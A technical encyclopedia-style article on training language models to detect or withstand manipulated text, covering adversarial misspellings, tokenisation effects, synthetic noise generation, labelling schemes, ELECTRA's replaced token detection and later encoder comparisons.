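# Training language models to detect manipulated text: discriminator objectives and character-level consistency losses

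## Manipulated text and the two ways to train against it

A language model learns to assign probabilities to text from large collections of mostly ordinary writing. Manipulated text is text that a person or procedure has altered, by changing characters, replacing words or inserting material, in a way that may change the model's behaviour. The original text is called the clean input. A change that a human reader barely notices can make a model mistake a positive film review for a negative one or garble a translation. Researchers have tried two kinds of extra training against this. Detection training teaches the model to mark the altered parts of an input. Consistency training, also called invariance training, teaches it to respond to the altered input as it would to the clean one. Both add a term to the loss, the number that training tries to minimise.

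### History: spam filters, translation and classification before 2020

*On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) traces the problem of manipulated text to 2004 and 2005 studies of attacks on spam classifiers. Spammers had a reason to misspell words, because a misspelled word could get past the filter and still be understood by the recipient.

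Neural machine translation renewed interest in the subject. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested systems trained on clean text with scrambled words, keyboard typos and real human errors collected from Wikipedia revisions and learners' essays. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale up to 100. One German-to-English system's score fell from 34.8 to 14.0 when human errors replaced about 40% of the words, and to 9.3 when they swapped two neighbouring letters in every word of four letters or more. In *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation*, Cheng, Tu and colleagues (2018) found that even without misspellings, replacing one word per sentence with a synonym changed about 70% of the translations.

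*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) reports that a single well-chosen character edit per sentence cut the accuracy of BERT, an early pretrained language model, from 90.3% to 45.8% when classifying film reviews. These figures come from systems far smaller than current ones, so they are more useful for explaining why people began to worry about such attacks than for describing how a 2026 model behaves.

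### Tokens, and why one letter matters

Most language models receive text as tokens rather than letters. Tokens are strings from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A tokeniser cuts the text into them, and the model looks up a learned vector for each. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025) gives the example of "dogs", which may be one token in one vocabulary but split into "dog" and "s" in another. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build a vocabulary, starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. WordPiece, the variant used in BERT, picks the merges that make its training text most probable. Under either method, common words tend to become single tokens, while rare strings, including most misspelled words, tend to be split into several.

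Ma, Cui and colleagues (2020) illustrate the consequence with "backhand" in *CharBERT*, which proposes adding character information to BERT. The tokeniser splits the word into "back" and "hand", but if the k is removed, it produces "b", "ach" and "and". Neither original token remains, although seven of the eight letters are still in the same order. When Ma and colleagues removed one random character from the nouns in part of CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of news text, about 78% of the words turned into completely different subwords, and 77% into a different number of subwords. The change in number complicates training because a token in the clean sentence may no longer have a counterpart in the altered one.

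That check used BERT's tokeniser, but newer ones break in the same way. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured five tokeniser families and found that, at a 10% corruption rate, one character edit changes 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word changes only 1.0 to 1.7. They also compared the next-token probabilities that language models produce for clean and noisy sentences, using a divergence that runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69. In a panel of models that they later retrained, corrupting 10% of characters gave 0.30, and deleting 10% of words gave 0.17. Some of that gap arises because a 10% character rate affects about four in ten five-letter words, a problem that the counts per edit avoid. The number of changed tokens does not fully explain the effect of an edit either. In the embedding models they tested, a word edit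 displaced the internal representation about three times as far as a character edit that changed the same number of tokens, since respelling a word, unlike deleting it, leaves a trace of the original.

Comparing finished models cannot isolate the effect of the tokeniser, because the models also differ in data and design. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 models of about a billion parameters, each with a different tokeniser but the same architecture, data mixture and starting values. Noise such as typos, scanning errors and lookalike characters reduced accuracy by an average of 15% in English and 21% in the four other languages, relative to clean text. The English drop ranged from 10% to 19% depending on the tokeniser. The questions were simple, and most of the models could answer them in clean form, so hard subject matter does not explain the drops.

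Larger models handle altered text somewhat better. When Altıntaş and colleagues trained one design at 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the average performance loss across all kinds of alteration was 26%, 26% and 22%, respectively. Size made a clear difference only for noise. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) similarly reports that, with typos in up to 16 tokens, larger models kept more of their accuracy but still lost some.

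### The loss and its two additions

Ordinary training minimises a language-modelling loss, which has two common forms. In the next-token form, the usual one for models that generate text, the model receives the tokens x_1 to x_(t−1) and gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss adds up the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed:

L_LM = −Σ_t log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

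A position adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. Translation models use the same sum, with the source sentence as additional context.

The masked-token form, which BERT uses, hides a share of the tokens, typically 15%, and has the model predict them from the words on both sides. Writing M for the set of hidden positions:

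L_LM = −Σ_(i in M) log P(x_i | all tokens outside M)

The difference affects detection because a masked-token model can use the text after a suspicious word to evaluate it, while a next-token model has no access to that text when it reaches the word.

Neither form contains anything about manipulation. A model may meet plenty of typos in its training text, but no part of the loss tells it that they are typos, or that the sentence around them means what it would have meant without them. The two extra kinds of training supply this, each through an auxiliary loss:

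L = L_LM + a·L_detect + b·L_consistency

L_detect measures how poorly the model distinguishes altered tokens from original ones. A procedure alters some of the training text and labels each token as original or altered. A discriminator, a classifier attached to the model or separate from it, estimates the probability that each token was altered. The loss is high when the discriminator gives the correct label a low probability. L_consistency does not need these labels. The model processes the clean and altered versions of the same input, and the loss measures how much the results differ. Methods that compare output probabilities usually use KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal. Some methods compare internal states instead.

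The weights a and b set how much each added term counts, and setting both to zero leaves only ordinary training. L_LM has to stay in the sum because a model that gave the same answer to every input would be useless but have a consistency loss of zero. Researchers have mostly tested these terms separately, and no known published experiment has trained a generative language model on all three at once.

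The most similar early loss is the translation loss of Cheng and colleagues. It also has three terms: the ordinary translation loss, α times an invariance loss, and β times the translation loss on the altered sentence. They set both weights to 1.0 after a search on held-out data. Their system also contains a discriminator, which is trained to predict from the internal representation whether the sentence was altered. The encoder, the part of the network that produces that representation, is trained to make the discriminator fail. This helps remove traces of the changes from the representation, so a discriminator in a design does not by itself mean that the finished model can report changes.

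### One misspelled sentence, two right answers

Pruthi and colleagues give the example of a film review that reads "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". The classifier rates it positive, but swapping two letters to get "beuatiful" turns the rating negative.

A detector should mark "beuatiful", or each of the tokens it is split into, and nothing else. The rating can still be wrong even when the marks are correct, so someone or another program has to act on them, perhaps by correcting the word or sending the review to a person. A consistency-trained model should give the same positive rating it would have given the clean review, with the same confidence. It can do this without indicating that the spelling was odd.

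Which objective to use depends on the application. Someone typing in a hurry wants the model to respond as if there were no typos, while the operator of a spam filter may want to know that a word was disguised, since the disguise is itself evidence. It is reasonable to want both from one model, but the losses can conflict, because an internal state that is identical for clean and altered text contains no information about the alteration.

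Consistency training also assumes that the edit preserved the text's meaning, which detection does not require. If an edit turns the German "Nacht" (night) into "nackt" (naked), a good translator should change its output. Ebrahimi and colleagues excluded such cases from their attacks by allowing only edits that did not produce another word in the vocabulary. A consistency loss that included such cases would train the model to ignore real differences. The label "altered" would still be correct for "nackt", but a detector would have little evidence of the edit because "nackt" is a valid German word.

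### Typos, test noise and adversaries

Altered text comes from accidents, from random edits that researchers make in tests, and from people who want the model to fail. A model's success on one of these kinds of text is weak evidence that it will handle the others.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulate accidental typos by replacing, inserting, deleting or transposing characters. To follow the patterns of human typing, their simulator replaces letters with nearby keys, swaps neighbouring letters only if different hands type them, and puts typos in long words more often. English readers judged an average of 10 of 15 of its sentences natural, compared with about 5 of 15 from a version that ignored the keyboard. The team then tested 18 open models. With one typo for every ten words, the Qwen models'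 scores fell from just over 50 to about 45 on a reading test, but barely changed on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Their scores on mathematical word problems fell from about 40 to 27, but only at seven typos for every ten words, well beyond ordinary typing. The models coped better with the human-like typos than with those that ignored the keyboard, possibly because their training text contained similar real typos.

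Random noise, such as replacing each character with some fixed probability, is easy to generate and repeat, which makes it useful for comparing models, but it is a poor substitute for human error. In Belinkov and Bisk's French experiments, a system trained on clean text scored 17.4 BLEU on human errors. After training on a mixture of scrambled words and keyboard slips, it scored 38 or 39 on those kinds of noise but only 18.7 on human errors. Training on human errors raised the score on them to 36.0, though overlap between the misspellings in the training and test sets helped a little. Of about 40 German errors that Belinkov and Bisk examined, roughly a third were phonetic spellings and another third were dropped letters, neither of which their noise procedures directly imitated.

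An adversary picks the change that does harm, so Pruthi and colleagues define robustness by the worst case. Let A(s) be the set of permitted alterations of a sentence s, C the classifier and y the correct label. The classifier scores 1 on s if C(s′) = y for every s′ in A(s), and 0 otherwise. Its robustness is the average of these scores over sentences. Random testing instead estimates the classifier's average accuracy over alterations. If a sentence has 200 possible one-character edits and exactly one of them makes the classifier wrong, the classifier will be right on 99.5% of random edits to that sentence, but its worst-case score will be 0.

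How much an adversary gains from choosing edits carefully depends on the goal. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared random edits with edits selected using the model's gradients, which show how each change would affect the loss. When the goal was only to spoil a German translation, inserting a random character into each word reduced the BLEU score to 4.3 and inserting a selected one reduced it to 3.9, so access to the model helped little. Selected edits succeeded far more often than random ones when the goal was to remove a particular word and leave the rest of the translation intact.

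The choice of input units can also affect robustness differently under random noise and under attack. In tests with random character noise, Tao and colleagues found that a model reading single characters kept 70% of its clean performance, against 49 to 55% for three models reading subwords. Against an adversary, Pruthi and colleagues found that models reading characters or word pieces were more vulnerable than models reading whole words. A whole-word model turns most misspellings into the same "unknown word" symbol, so the attacker has few distinct inputs to try, whereas a finer-grained model receives a new input for every edit. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they do not show a reversal within a single system, but they do make it unsafe to infer resistance to attack from resistance to noise. An attacker who knows that a model has a detector can also search for edits that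 the detector misses.

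## Making and labelling manipulated training text

Detection training needs text with its altered parts marked, and consistency training needs altered text alongside its clean version. Ready-made material of either kind is scarce, so researchers usually alter ordinary text with a program. The program keeps the clean version and records its changes, so it produces pairs and labels without human work. According to the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), studies use synthetic misspellings more than any other kind. However, synthetic alterations may differ from the mistakes people make or the edits an attacker would choose.

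### Altering characters

The usual operations drop a character, add one, swap two adjacent ones, or replace a letter with one beside it on the keyboard. Moradi and Samwald (2021) give an example of each in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*: "discovered" becomes "discovred", "first" becomes "firsdt", "language" becomes "lnaguage" and "Minister" becomes "Monister". Their program drops or adds characters only inside words of at least three letters, which helps keep them readable. Character operations need no dictionary and rarely change the meaning, though they can accidentally turn the German "Nacht" (night) into "nackt" (naked).

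Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, tested which operations are worth training on. They left 60% of training tokens unchanged and applied deletions, insertions, random substitutions and swaps to 10% each. They drew new noise on every pass through the data, so each sentence appeared with different errors each time. The test text contained real misspellings. With the maximum number of these in the German test text, training on all four operations raised the BLEU score from 12.5 to 23.3. The score was 15.0 when they trained without deletions, 18.8 without insertions, 20.2 without substitutions and 23.1 without swaps.

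Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions matter because they shift the remaining letters and change the word's length. This could explain why Belinkov and Bisk, whose synthetic noise included neither, saw so little benefit on real errors. The ranking may not hold for models that read subword tokens, because the model in this experiment built each word from its characters.

A trained model can also generate errors. One method is back-translation, in which a model learns to turn correct text into faulty text. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (2021) notes that the method can produce high-quality examples but requires a lot of training data.

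Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, allows alterations that a reader cannot see. Some characters are invisible on screen, and many letters have look-alikes in other alphabets. The altered text reaches the model as different tokens but keeps its meaning, so it suits consistency training. Labelling text for detection needs more care because some scripts and emoji use invisible characters legitimately.

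### Replacing words

A replaced word is usually spelled correctly, so a detector has to judge whether it fits the context. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) samples replacements from a small language model, which tends to choose plausible words. This produces many examples without a dictionary, but the new words often change the meaning, so they suit detection better than consistency training. *Learning to Sample Replacements for ELECTRA Pre-Training* (2021) adds a component that estimates the discriminator's loss for each possible replacement, so that training can favour the harder ones. Training on sampled words can also help detect real attacks. *RTD-Guard* (2026) uses a discriminator trained this way, with no further training, to locate words that an attacker substituted.

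Choosing replacement words from a dictionary gives more control over meaning. In *CLINE*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2021) replace about 40% of a sentence's tokens with synonyms to make one copy, and about 20% with antonyms or random words to make another. A consistency loss can use the synonym copy, but should not train the model to treat the antonym copy like the original.

Replacing a word with a synonym can still give the wrong meaning, because a dictionary lists synonyms for every sense of the word. *Intergenerational Test Generation for Natural Language Processing Applications* (2023) gives the example of "to date" becoming "to appointment". Moradi and Samwald therefore recommend checking that a sentence with altered words still makes sense and matches its label. If it does not, the sentence must be relabelled or removed.

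Some replacement words imitate mistakes. *Visual Cues and Error Correction for Translation Robustness* (2021) includes replacements that sound like the original word or differ from it by a small edit.

### Searching for damaging alterations

A program can also generate many altered versions of a text, run a model on them and keep the most damaging one. *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (2019), which proposes a detector called DISP, selects alterations this way. The search needs a limit on what it may change. One limit in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) allows up to two swaps and two keyboard-neighbour replacements. Even with this limit, a 100-character headline has several hundred million possible versions if each letter has about five neighbouring keys, so the program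 can try only a small fraction of them.

Alterations selected by search resemble an attack more closely than random ones. However, selecting them requires running the model on every candidate, and they may exploit weaknesses that other models do not share. Edits that change the meaning of the text also tend to change the model's answer, so the search may favour edits that are unsuitable for consistency training.

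### When one token becomes three

A tokeniser might split "The museum opens at noon." into six tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. If a program swaps two letters to produce "The musuem opens at noon.", the tokeniser may have no token for "musuem" and split it into "mus", "ue" and "m", giving eight tokens in total.

Comparing the two lists position by position gives the wrong labels, because every token after the misspelling has moved two places. The program can avoid this by working from characters:

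1. It marks the characters it changed, here the "u" and "e" in the middle of the word.
2. It runs the tokeniser on the altered sentence and records which characters each token covers.
3. It labels a token as altered if the token covers a marked character or, under a broader rule, if it belongs to a word that contains one.

| Altered sentence | Clean token in the same position | Label by position | Label by marked character | Label by whole word |
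|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | The | original | original | original |
| mus | museum | altered | original | altered |
| ue | opens | altered | altered | altered |
| m | at | altered | original | altered |
| opens | noon | altered | original | original |
| at | . | altered | original | original |
| noon | none | none | original | original |
| . | none | none | original | original |

The marked-character rule locates the edit precisely but does not label "mus" and "m" as altered, though they too are in the sentence only because of the edit. The whole-word rule labels all three pieces as altered. One misspelling then adds three terms to the loss, which the program can correct by dividing their weight by three. A next-token model also processes "mus" before it reaches the swapped letters, so labelling only the last piece of the word would suit such a model better.

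Deletions need a separate labelling rule because they leave no character to mark. If the program drops the "s" from "museum" to give "mueum", it can mark a neighbouring letter or the whole word. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by training their model to predict the whole original word from a separate list of 30,000 words.

Some tokenisers omit the leading space when they decode a token alone. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether models notice tampering with their own output, therefore decodes each candidate token together with its neighbours to confirm where the word begins and ends. This still leaves some occurrences unchanged, so the benchmark reports the share it replaced.

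### Labels for characters, words, tokens and whole texts

Character labels are exact and do not depend on the tokeniser, but a model that processes tokens normally has no separate output for each character. Word labels match what a person would underline, though they are harder to define in languages written without spaces. Token labels fit the model's outputs once the program has aligned them. A label for the whole text needs no alignment and is enough for a filter that only accepts or rejects messages, but it does not mark where the alteration is.

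*R2D2* (2022), a method for training models to write text from structured data, has versions with sentence labels and with token labels, and describes the token task as harder. Its token-level discriminator classifies each token using the source data and the text up to that point, so token labels can also work in a model that generates text from left to right.

Finer labels make the classes less balanced. Suppose half the training texts are altered, each with one misspelling among its 20 words. The whole-text labels are evenly split, but only one word in 40 is altered. A detector that labelled every word original would be 97.5% accurate but find none of the misspellings.

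### Replacements that are not mistakes

A program may replace "primary" with "main" in a phrase about the primary function of the immune system, and the new phrase is equally good. *Language Model Pre-training on True Negatives* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "false negative" for an acceptable alternative that training treats as wrong. In detector evaluation, the same term means an alteration that the detector missed.

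To estimate how often masked-token training treats an acceptable word as an error, Zhang and colleagues looked for predictions that WordNet, a lexical database, lists as synonyms of the hidden word. About 7% of text sequences contained at least one. These synonyms made up 1.3 to 1.6% of the predictions that did not match the original word. The count leaves out acceptable alternatives that are not synonyms, but it may include synonyms that do not fit the context.

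The paper tests two remedies. Hard correction removes a position from the loss if the model's prediction is a listed synonym. If M is the set of hidden positions in sentence s, w_k the original word, r_k the prediction and V[w_k] the list of synonyms, the loss becomes:

L_HC = −Σ_(k in M, r_k not in V[w_k]) log P(w_k | s)

When applied to ELECTRA, hard correction also changes the discriminator's label for that position from "replaced" to "original". It does not apply to words that the tokeniser splits into several pieces. Soft regularisation needs no synonym list. It adds a penalty that is smaller when the predicted word's vector e′_k points in a similar direction to the original word's vector e_k, averaged over the N hidden positions:

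L_SR = (1/N) Σ_k (1 − cos(e_k, e′_k))

Zhang and colleagues compared models trained for the same number of steps. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, a small ELECTRA model averaged 80.4 without either remedy, 81.4 with hard correction and 81.9 with soft regularisation. Hard correction lowered the score slightly on three of the eight tasks, and about two thirds of its average gain came from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical. A larger ELECTRA model improved from 87.7 to 88.4 with hard correction and to 88.3 with soft regularisation.

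They also tested the small models on questions about a passage, scored by the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference. Replacing words with WordNet synonyms lowered the ordinary model's score from 80.7 to 74.7. The score fell from 82.3 to 79.7 with hard correction and from 78.7 to 75.7 with soft regularisation. The synonym test favours hard correction, which had used WordNet synonyms in training. Adding a distracting sentence instead lowered the scores to 25.6 for the ordinary model, 34.1 with hard correction and 37.2 with soft regularisation, so both remedies helped but left the models easy to mislead.

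None of these tests measured how accurately the discriminator marked altered tokens. Changing the label for synonyms could harm a detector meant to catch attacks, because attackers use synonyms too. Wang and colleagues label their synonym replacements as replaced, which is better if the label should mean that someone changed the word. Hard correction makes more sense if the label should mean that the word is wrong.

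### How much text to alter

Published alteration rates vary. Clark and colleagues select 15% of tokens for replacement. Ma and colleagues add character noise to 15% of words and reduce ordinary masking from 15% to 10% so that the sequence does not lose too much information. Karpukhin and colleagues alter up to 40% of tokens. A higher rate provides more altered examples per text but leaves less intact context for judging them or recovering the originals.

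Most robustness studies train on a mixture of original and noisy text, according to *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*. The mixture that Karpukhin and colleagues used changed scores on clean text by less than one BLEU point in each of three languages. Belinkov and Bisk instead replaced every French word for which they had a real misspelling, and the score on clean text fell from 42.5 to 28.8. A likely reason is that the model rarely saw those words spelled correctly. The share of altered words cannot fully explain the drop, because scrambling the letters of all the words reduced the clean score only to 39.5.

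Detectors also need clean examples to learn when not to flag a text. The share of altered texts in training affects how to interpret a detector's output. If half the training texts are altered but only one in a thousand is altered in use, the detector will overestimate the probability that a text is altered unless its output is adjusted.

### Whether honest typos count

Ordinary text contains typos before a program alters it. Automatic labelling marks these typos as original but marks the same misspellings as altered when the program produces them. In tests of DISP, a spelling corrector caught most character-level attacks but had low precision, because most of the misspellings it corrected were not part of an attack.

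Whether to label honest typos as altered matters only for detection, and the choice depends on how the detector will be used. If it finds words for repair, it makes sense to label every typo as altered. If a flag may lead to a blocked message or an accusation, honest typos should be labelled as original, and the training text can include realistic examples of them alongside deliberately damaging edits labelled as altered. This cannot settle every case, since "musuem" looks the same whether a spammer or a hurried visitor typed it.

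### Kinds of alteration to hold out

Training on synthetic noise barely helped Belinkov and Bisk's translation models handle human errors. Training on scrambled letters also didn't help with keyboard errors, or the reverse. A French model trained on fully scrambled words scored 39.7 BLEU on fully scrambled words and 39.5 on words with two letters swapped, but only 3.1 on keyboard errors. A model trained on keyboard errors scored 38.9 on keyboard errors and 1.1 on scrambled words. Testing each model only on the kind of noise it was trained on would have missed this failure, even with new sentences.

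*Latent Undertow* (2026) studies probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal states. It applies at least one of four kinds of small edit to every training sample. At a false positive rate of 1%, a probe trained this way detected 97.5% of its targets in unaltered text and 93.8% to 98.0% in altered text, depending on the edit. The test edits were of the same kinds used in training, so these figures do not show how the probe would handle unfamiliar edits.

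Researchers can test a model on manipulations held out of training, such as a whole operation, a higher rate or a separate source of errors. *Word Shape Matters* (2020) tests each model on every kind of synthetic noise in the study, including at two and three times the training rate. Karpukhin and colleagues kept real misspellings for testing, partly because such errors are hard to collect and vary between groups of writers. They also tested on Reddit posts, where training on noise changed translation scores little, from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English and from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French. The posts differed from standard text mainly in vocabulary and style, with shortened forms such as "catho" for "catholique" that a single random character edit would not produce.

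## Training a discriminator to mark replaced tokens

The best-known way to train a discriminator on altered text is replaced token detection. A program replaces some tokens in a text, and the model labels every token as original or replaced. Clark and colleagues introduced the task in ELECTRA to pretrain encoders with less compute. Encoders are models that read a whole text in both directions and produce a vector for each token instead of writing new text. The task was not designed to detect manipulation, and almost none of the published results measure how well it does so.

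### How ELECTRA trains

ELECTRA consists of two networks, a generator and a discriminator. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program picks about 15% of the positions at random and puts a mask symbol in each.
2. The generator, a small masked-token model, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at each masked position.
3. The program samples a token from those probabilities and puts it in the gap. If the sample happens to be the original token, it counts as original.
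4. The discriminator reads the completed text and estimates, for every token, the probability that it is a replacement.
5. The generator's weights change to reduce its masked-token loss, and the discriminator's weights change to reduce the detection loss.

After pretraining, Clark and colleagues discard the generator. They fine-tune the discriminator, training it further with a new output layer on a task such as classifying film reviews.

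Let q_t be the predicted probability that token t is a replacement, and let y_t be 1 if it really is one and 0 otherwise. The detection loss is:

L_detect = −Σ_t [ y_t log q_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − q_t) ]

The total loss is L = L_LM + 50·L_detect, where L_LM is the generator's masked-token loss. Clark and colleagues chose the weight of 50 from five values between 1 and 100. A high weight makes sense because a choice between two labels usually produces a much smaller loss than a choice among 30,000 tokens.

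The generator and discriminator share their embeddings, the vectors they look up for each token. In a test with two networks of equal size, sharing the token embeddings raised the average score on the GLUE language-understanding tasks from 83.6 to 84.3. Sharing all the weights gave 84.4, too small a further gain to justify making the generator as large as the discriminator. The discriminator learned best from a generator a quarter to half its size, perhaps because a stronger one made the task too hard. For their largest model, Clark and colleagues masked 25% of the tokens, because at 15% the generator guessed the original token so often that few tokens were replaced.

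### A worked example

Suppose the original text is "The pilot landed the plane" and the generator's sample turns it into "The pilot opened the plane". The discriminator might produce these probabilities:

| Token | Replaced? | Predicted probability of replacement | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | no | 0.10 | −log 0.90 = 0.105 |
| pilot | no | 0.05 | −log 0.95 = 0.051 |
| opened | yes | 0.70 | −log 0.70 = 0.357 |
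| the | no | 0.10 | −log 0.90 = 0.105 |
| plane | no | 0.20 | −log 0.80 = 0.223 |

The sum is about 0.84. With a cut-off at 0.5, the discriminator would label all five tokens correctly, but the loss also penalises low confidence in a correct label. For comparison, a detector that gave every token a 0.2 probability of being a replacement, based only on the fact that one in five was replaced, would have a loss of 2.50.

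Multiplying the discriminator's loss of 0.84 by 50 gives 42, far more than the generator is likely to add for its one masked token. The two losses compete directly only over the shared embeddings, so the imbalance matters less than it seems to.

### Why the generator does not try to fool the discriminator

ELECTRA's design resembles a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce fakes that a discriminator cannot recognise. However, ELECTRA's generator is trained by maximum likelihood to assign a higher probability to the original token, and this objective does not depend on the discriminator's output.

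The obstacle to adversarial training is the sampling step, because gradients cannot pass through it. Gradient training depends on how a small change in the generator's weights would change the discriminator's loss. Sampling selects one whole token, so a small change in the probabilities usually leaves the text unchanged and occasionally substitutes a different token.

Clark and colleagues tried training the generator with reinforcement learning, using the discriminator's loss as the reward. This generator recovered 58% of masked tokens, compared with 65% for one of the same size trained by maximum likelihood. It also put most of its probability on a single token at each position, which made the replacements less varied. A discriminator trained against it still did better than BERT on downstream tasks, but worse than the standard ELECTRA.

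Training the two networks together also helps because the generator starts out weak, so its first replacements are easy to spot. When Clark and colleagues trained the generator first and then froze it, the discriminator sometimes learned only to call every token original, unless it started from the generator's weights. In *ModernELECTRA*, Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) freeze the generator anyway, but recreate the easy start by sampling replacements at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. For their English model, they lowered the temperature from 1.5 to 1.03 over the first 50,000 steps and to 0.90 by step 185,000.

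### The results of 2020, and a dispute about their cause

ELECTRA's original results were strong for their time. At 14 million parameters, it averaged 79.9 on GLUE, while a BERT model of the same size trained with the same data and computation averaged 75.1. At 110 million parameters, the scores were 85.1 and 82.2. A 335-million-parameter ELECTRA used less than a quarter of the computation of RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained successor to BERT, and scored about the same (89.0 against 88.9). A BERT model that Clark and colleagues trained with the same computation as this ELECTRA scored 87.2.

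To find out where the gain came from, they trained models on tasks that lie between BERT's and ELECTRA's:

| Training task | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|
| Label every token as original or replaced (ELECTRA) | 85.0 |
| Read text with replacements and recover the original token at every position | 84.3 |
| Read text with replacements and recover the original only at the selected 15% of positions | 82.4 |
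| Label only the selected 15% of positions | 82.4 |
| Read text with mask symbols and recover the hidden tokens (BERT) | 82.2 |

Replacing the mask symbols with real words accounts for only 0.2 points of the gain. Most of the rest comes from learning from every position rather than 15% of them, whether the model labels tokens or recovers the originals.

Xu, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *MC-BERT*, dispute this explanation. They found that an ELECTRA variant whose detection loss covered only half the positions did only slightly worse, while a variant that had to pick the correct word from the entire vocabulary at every position did much worse. They concluded that ELECTRA learns quickly because choosing between two labels is easy.

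The experiments differ enough that both explanations may be partly right. An easy task may speed up early learning, while the number of positions may affect the model's final quality. Half the positions is still over three times as many as 15%. Xu and colleagues compared the variants only during the first fifth of training, when an easy task should help most. Clark and colleagues also gave their model that recovered every token a separate output for copying the input, which handles the many unchanged positions.

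Xu and colleagues make a second criticism, that the labels contain less information than the original text. Someone who has both the original and the altered version can work out every label. The reverse is not true, since a label on "opened" does not reveal that the word used to be "landed". If X is the original text, X′ the altered text and Z the labels, the uncertainty that remains after reading X′ obeys:

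H(X | X′) ≥ H(Z | X′)

A model can learn to detect replaced tokens without learning everything it would need to restore the originals. In one comparison, ELECTRA scored 64.3 on judging whether sentences are grammatical, against 57.4 for a masked-token model, but its lead on the other tasks averaged only 1.9 points. Clark and colleagues had earlier noticed the same strength and suggested that spotting ungrammatical sentences closely resembles spotting fake tokens.

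Xu and colleagues propose an alternative, MC-BERT, in which the model chooses at each position from a few candidate words and a "none of the above" option. On the seven tasks other than grammar, MC-BERT averaged 86.8 and ELECTRA averaged 86.5. This is weak support for the claim that detection teaches less about meaning, because MC-BERT led on only two of those tasks, both with fewer than 4,000 training examples, and ELECTRA led on the other five.

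### Comparisons with masked-token encoders in 2025 and 2026

Replaced token detection remained in use mainly through DeBERTaV3, a 2021 encoder that combines it with an attention mechanism that handles token content and position separately. The main alternative is ModernBERT, a 2024 encoder trained to predict masked tokens and designed for speed and long inputs. Their base versions have almost the same GLUE average, 88.1 for DeBERTaV3 and 88.4 for ModernBERT, but their training data differ.

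In *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025) compared the two designs on the same training data. They trained a French ModernBERT on the corpus used for CamemBERTaV2, a French model of the DeBERTaV3 type. CamemBERTaV2 scored higher on all five tasks, with 93.4 against 92.0 for finding names, 83.0 against 81.3 for answering questions about a passage, and 84.8 against 83.3 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its lead of 0.3 on recognising paraphrases is smaller than the variation between runs. CamemBERTaV2 was trained on one pass through the corpus, and ModernBERT on about three.

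CamemBERTaV2 scored better than ModernBERT but took more computing time to train, with about 2,700 GPU-hours for its single pass compared with 1,300 for ModernBERT's trillion tokens. Antoun and colleagues attribute much of the extra computing time to software optimisations that DeBERTa models lacked at the time. Their comparison cannot show how much of the quality gain comes from replaced token detection, because the models also use different attention mechanisms.

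The ranking reverses when the encoder has to turn a text into a single vector for search. Shtopko and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which the base models received identical fine-tuning for retrieval. DeBERTaV3 scored 20.2 out of 100, BERT 38.9 and ModernBERT 41.6. They attribute DeBERTaV3's low score to its training task. In detection, the last layer only has to produce one yes-or-no answer per token, so it can drop any information that does not help with that answer, including the token's identity. Two findings support this explanation. ELECTRA's last layer represents sentence meaning less well than its earlier layers, and DeBERTa models trained on masked tokens do not have the retrieval problem, which makes the attention mechanism an unlikely cause.

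An obvious remedy is to train the discriminator to recover the original tokens as well, but the two tasks conflict because they use the same vector. At a replaced position, the vector has to indicate that the current word does not fit and also represent the original word. Shtopko and colleagues avoid part of this conflict by choosing a window of 3 to 12 tokens around each token and predicting the original token from the vectors at the two ends of the window.

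This extra loss had a weight of only 0.003. A higher weight improved scores on embedding tasks, such as search and sentence similarity, but lowered them on GLUE. The 31-million-parameter English model scored 86.0 on GLUE, compared with 83.5 for Ettin, a masked-token encoder of about the same size, and roughly matched it on embedding tasks. The GLUE figures come from the best setting found in a search with a single random seed, and the two models differ in data and architecture, so the 2.5-point lead is only suggestive evidence that the training task itself helped.

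### SCRIPT: a model that criticises its own guesses

ELECTRA trains a generator and then discards it. *SCRIPT* (Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues, 2021) uses one network both to generate replacements and to detect them. The network first predicts the hidden tokens in the masked text. SCRIPT fills the gaps with tokens sampled from these predictions, and the same network then classifies every token in the completed text as original or replaced.

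It does this without an extra output layer. A masked-token model gives each vocabulary token v a score s_v, and the predicted probability of that token is exp(s_v) divided by the sum of exp(s) over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same number to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the general level of the scores is free to carry another message. SCRIPT uses it for detection:

q_t = 1 / (1 + Σ_v exp(s_v))

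If the sum is 1, the token has an even chance of being a replacement. A higher sum means the token is probably original. Training minimises L_LM + 50·L_detect, as in ELECTRA, but here both losses train all the weights.

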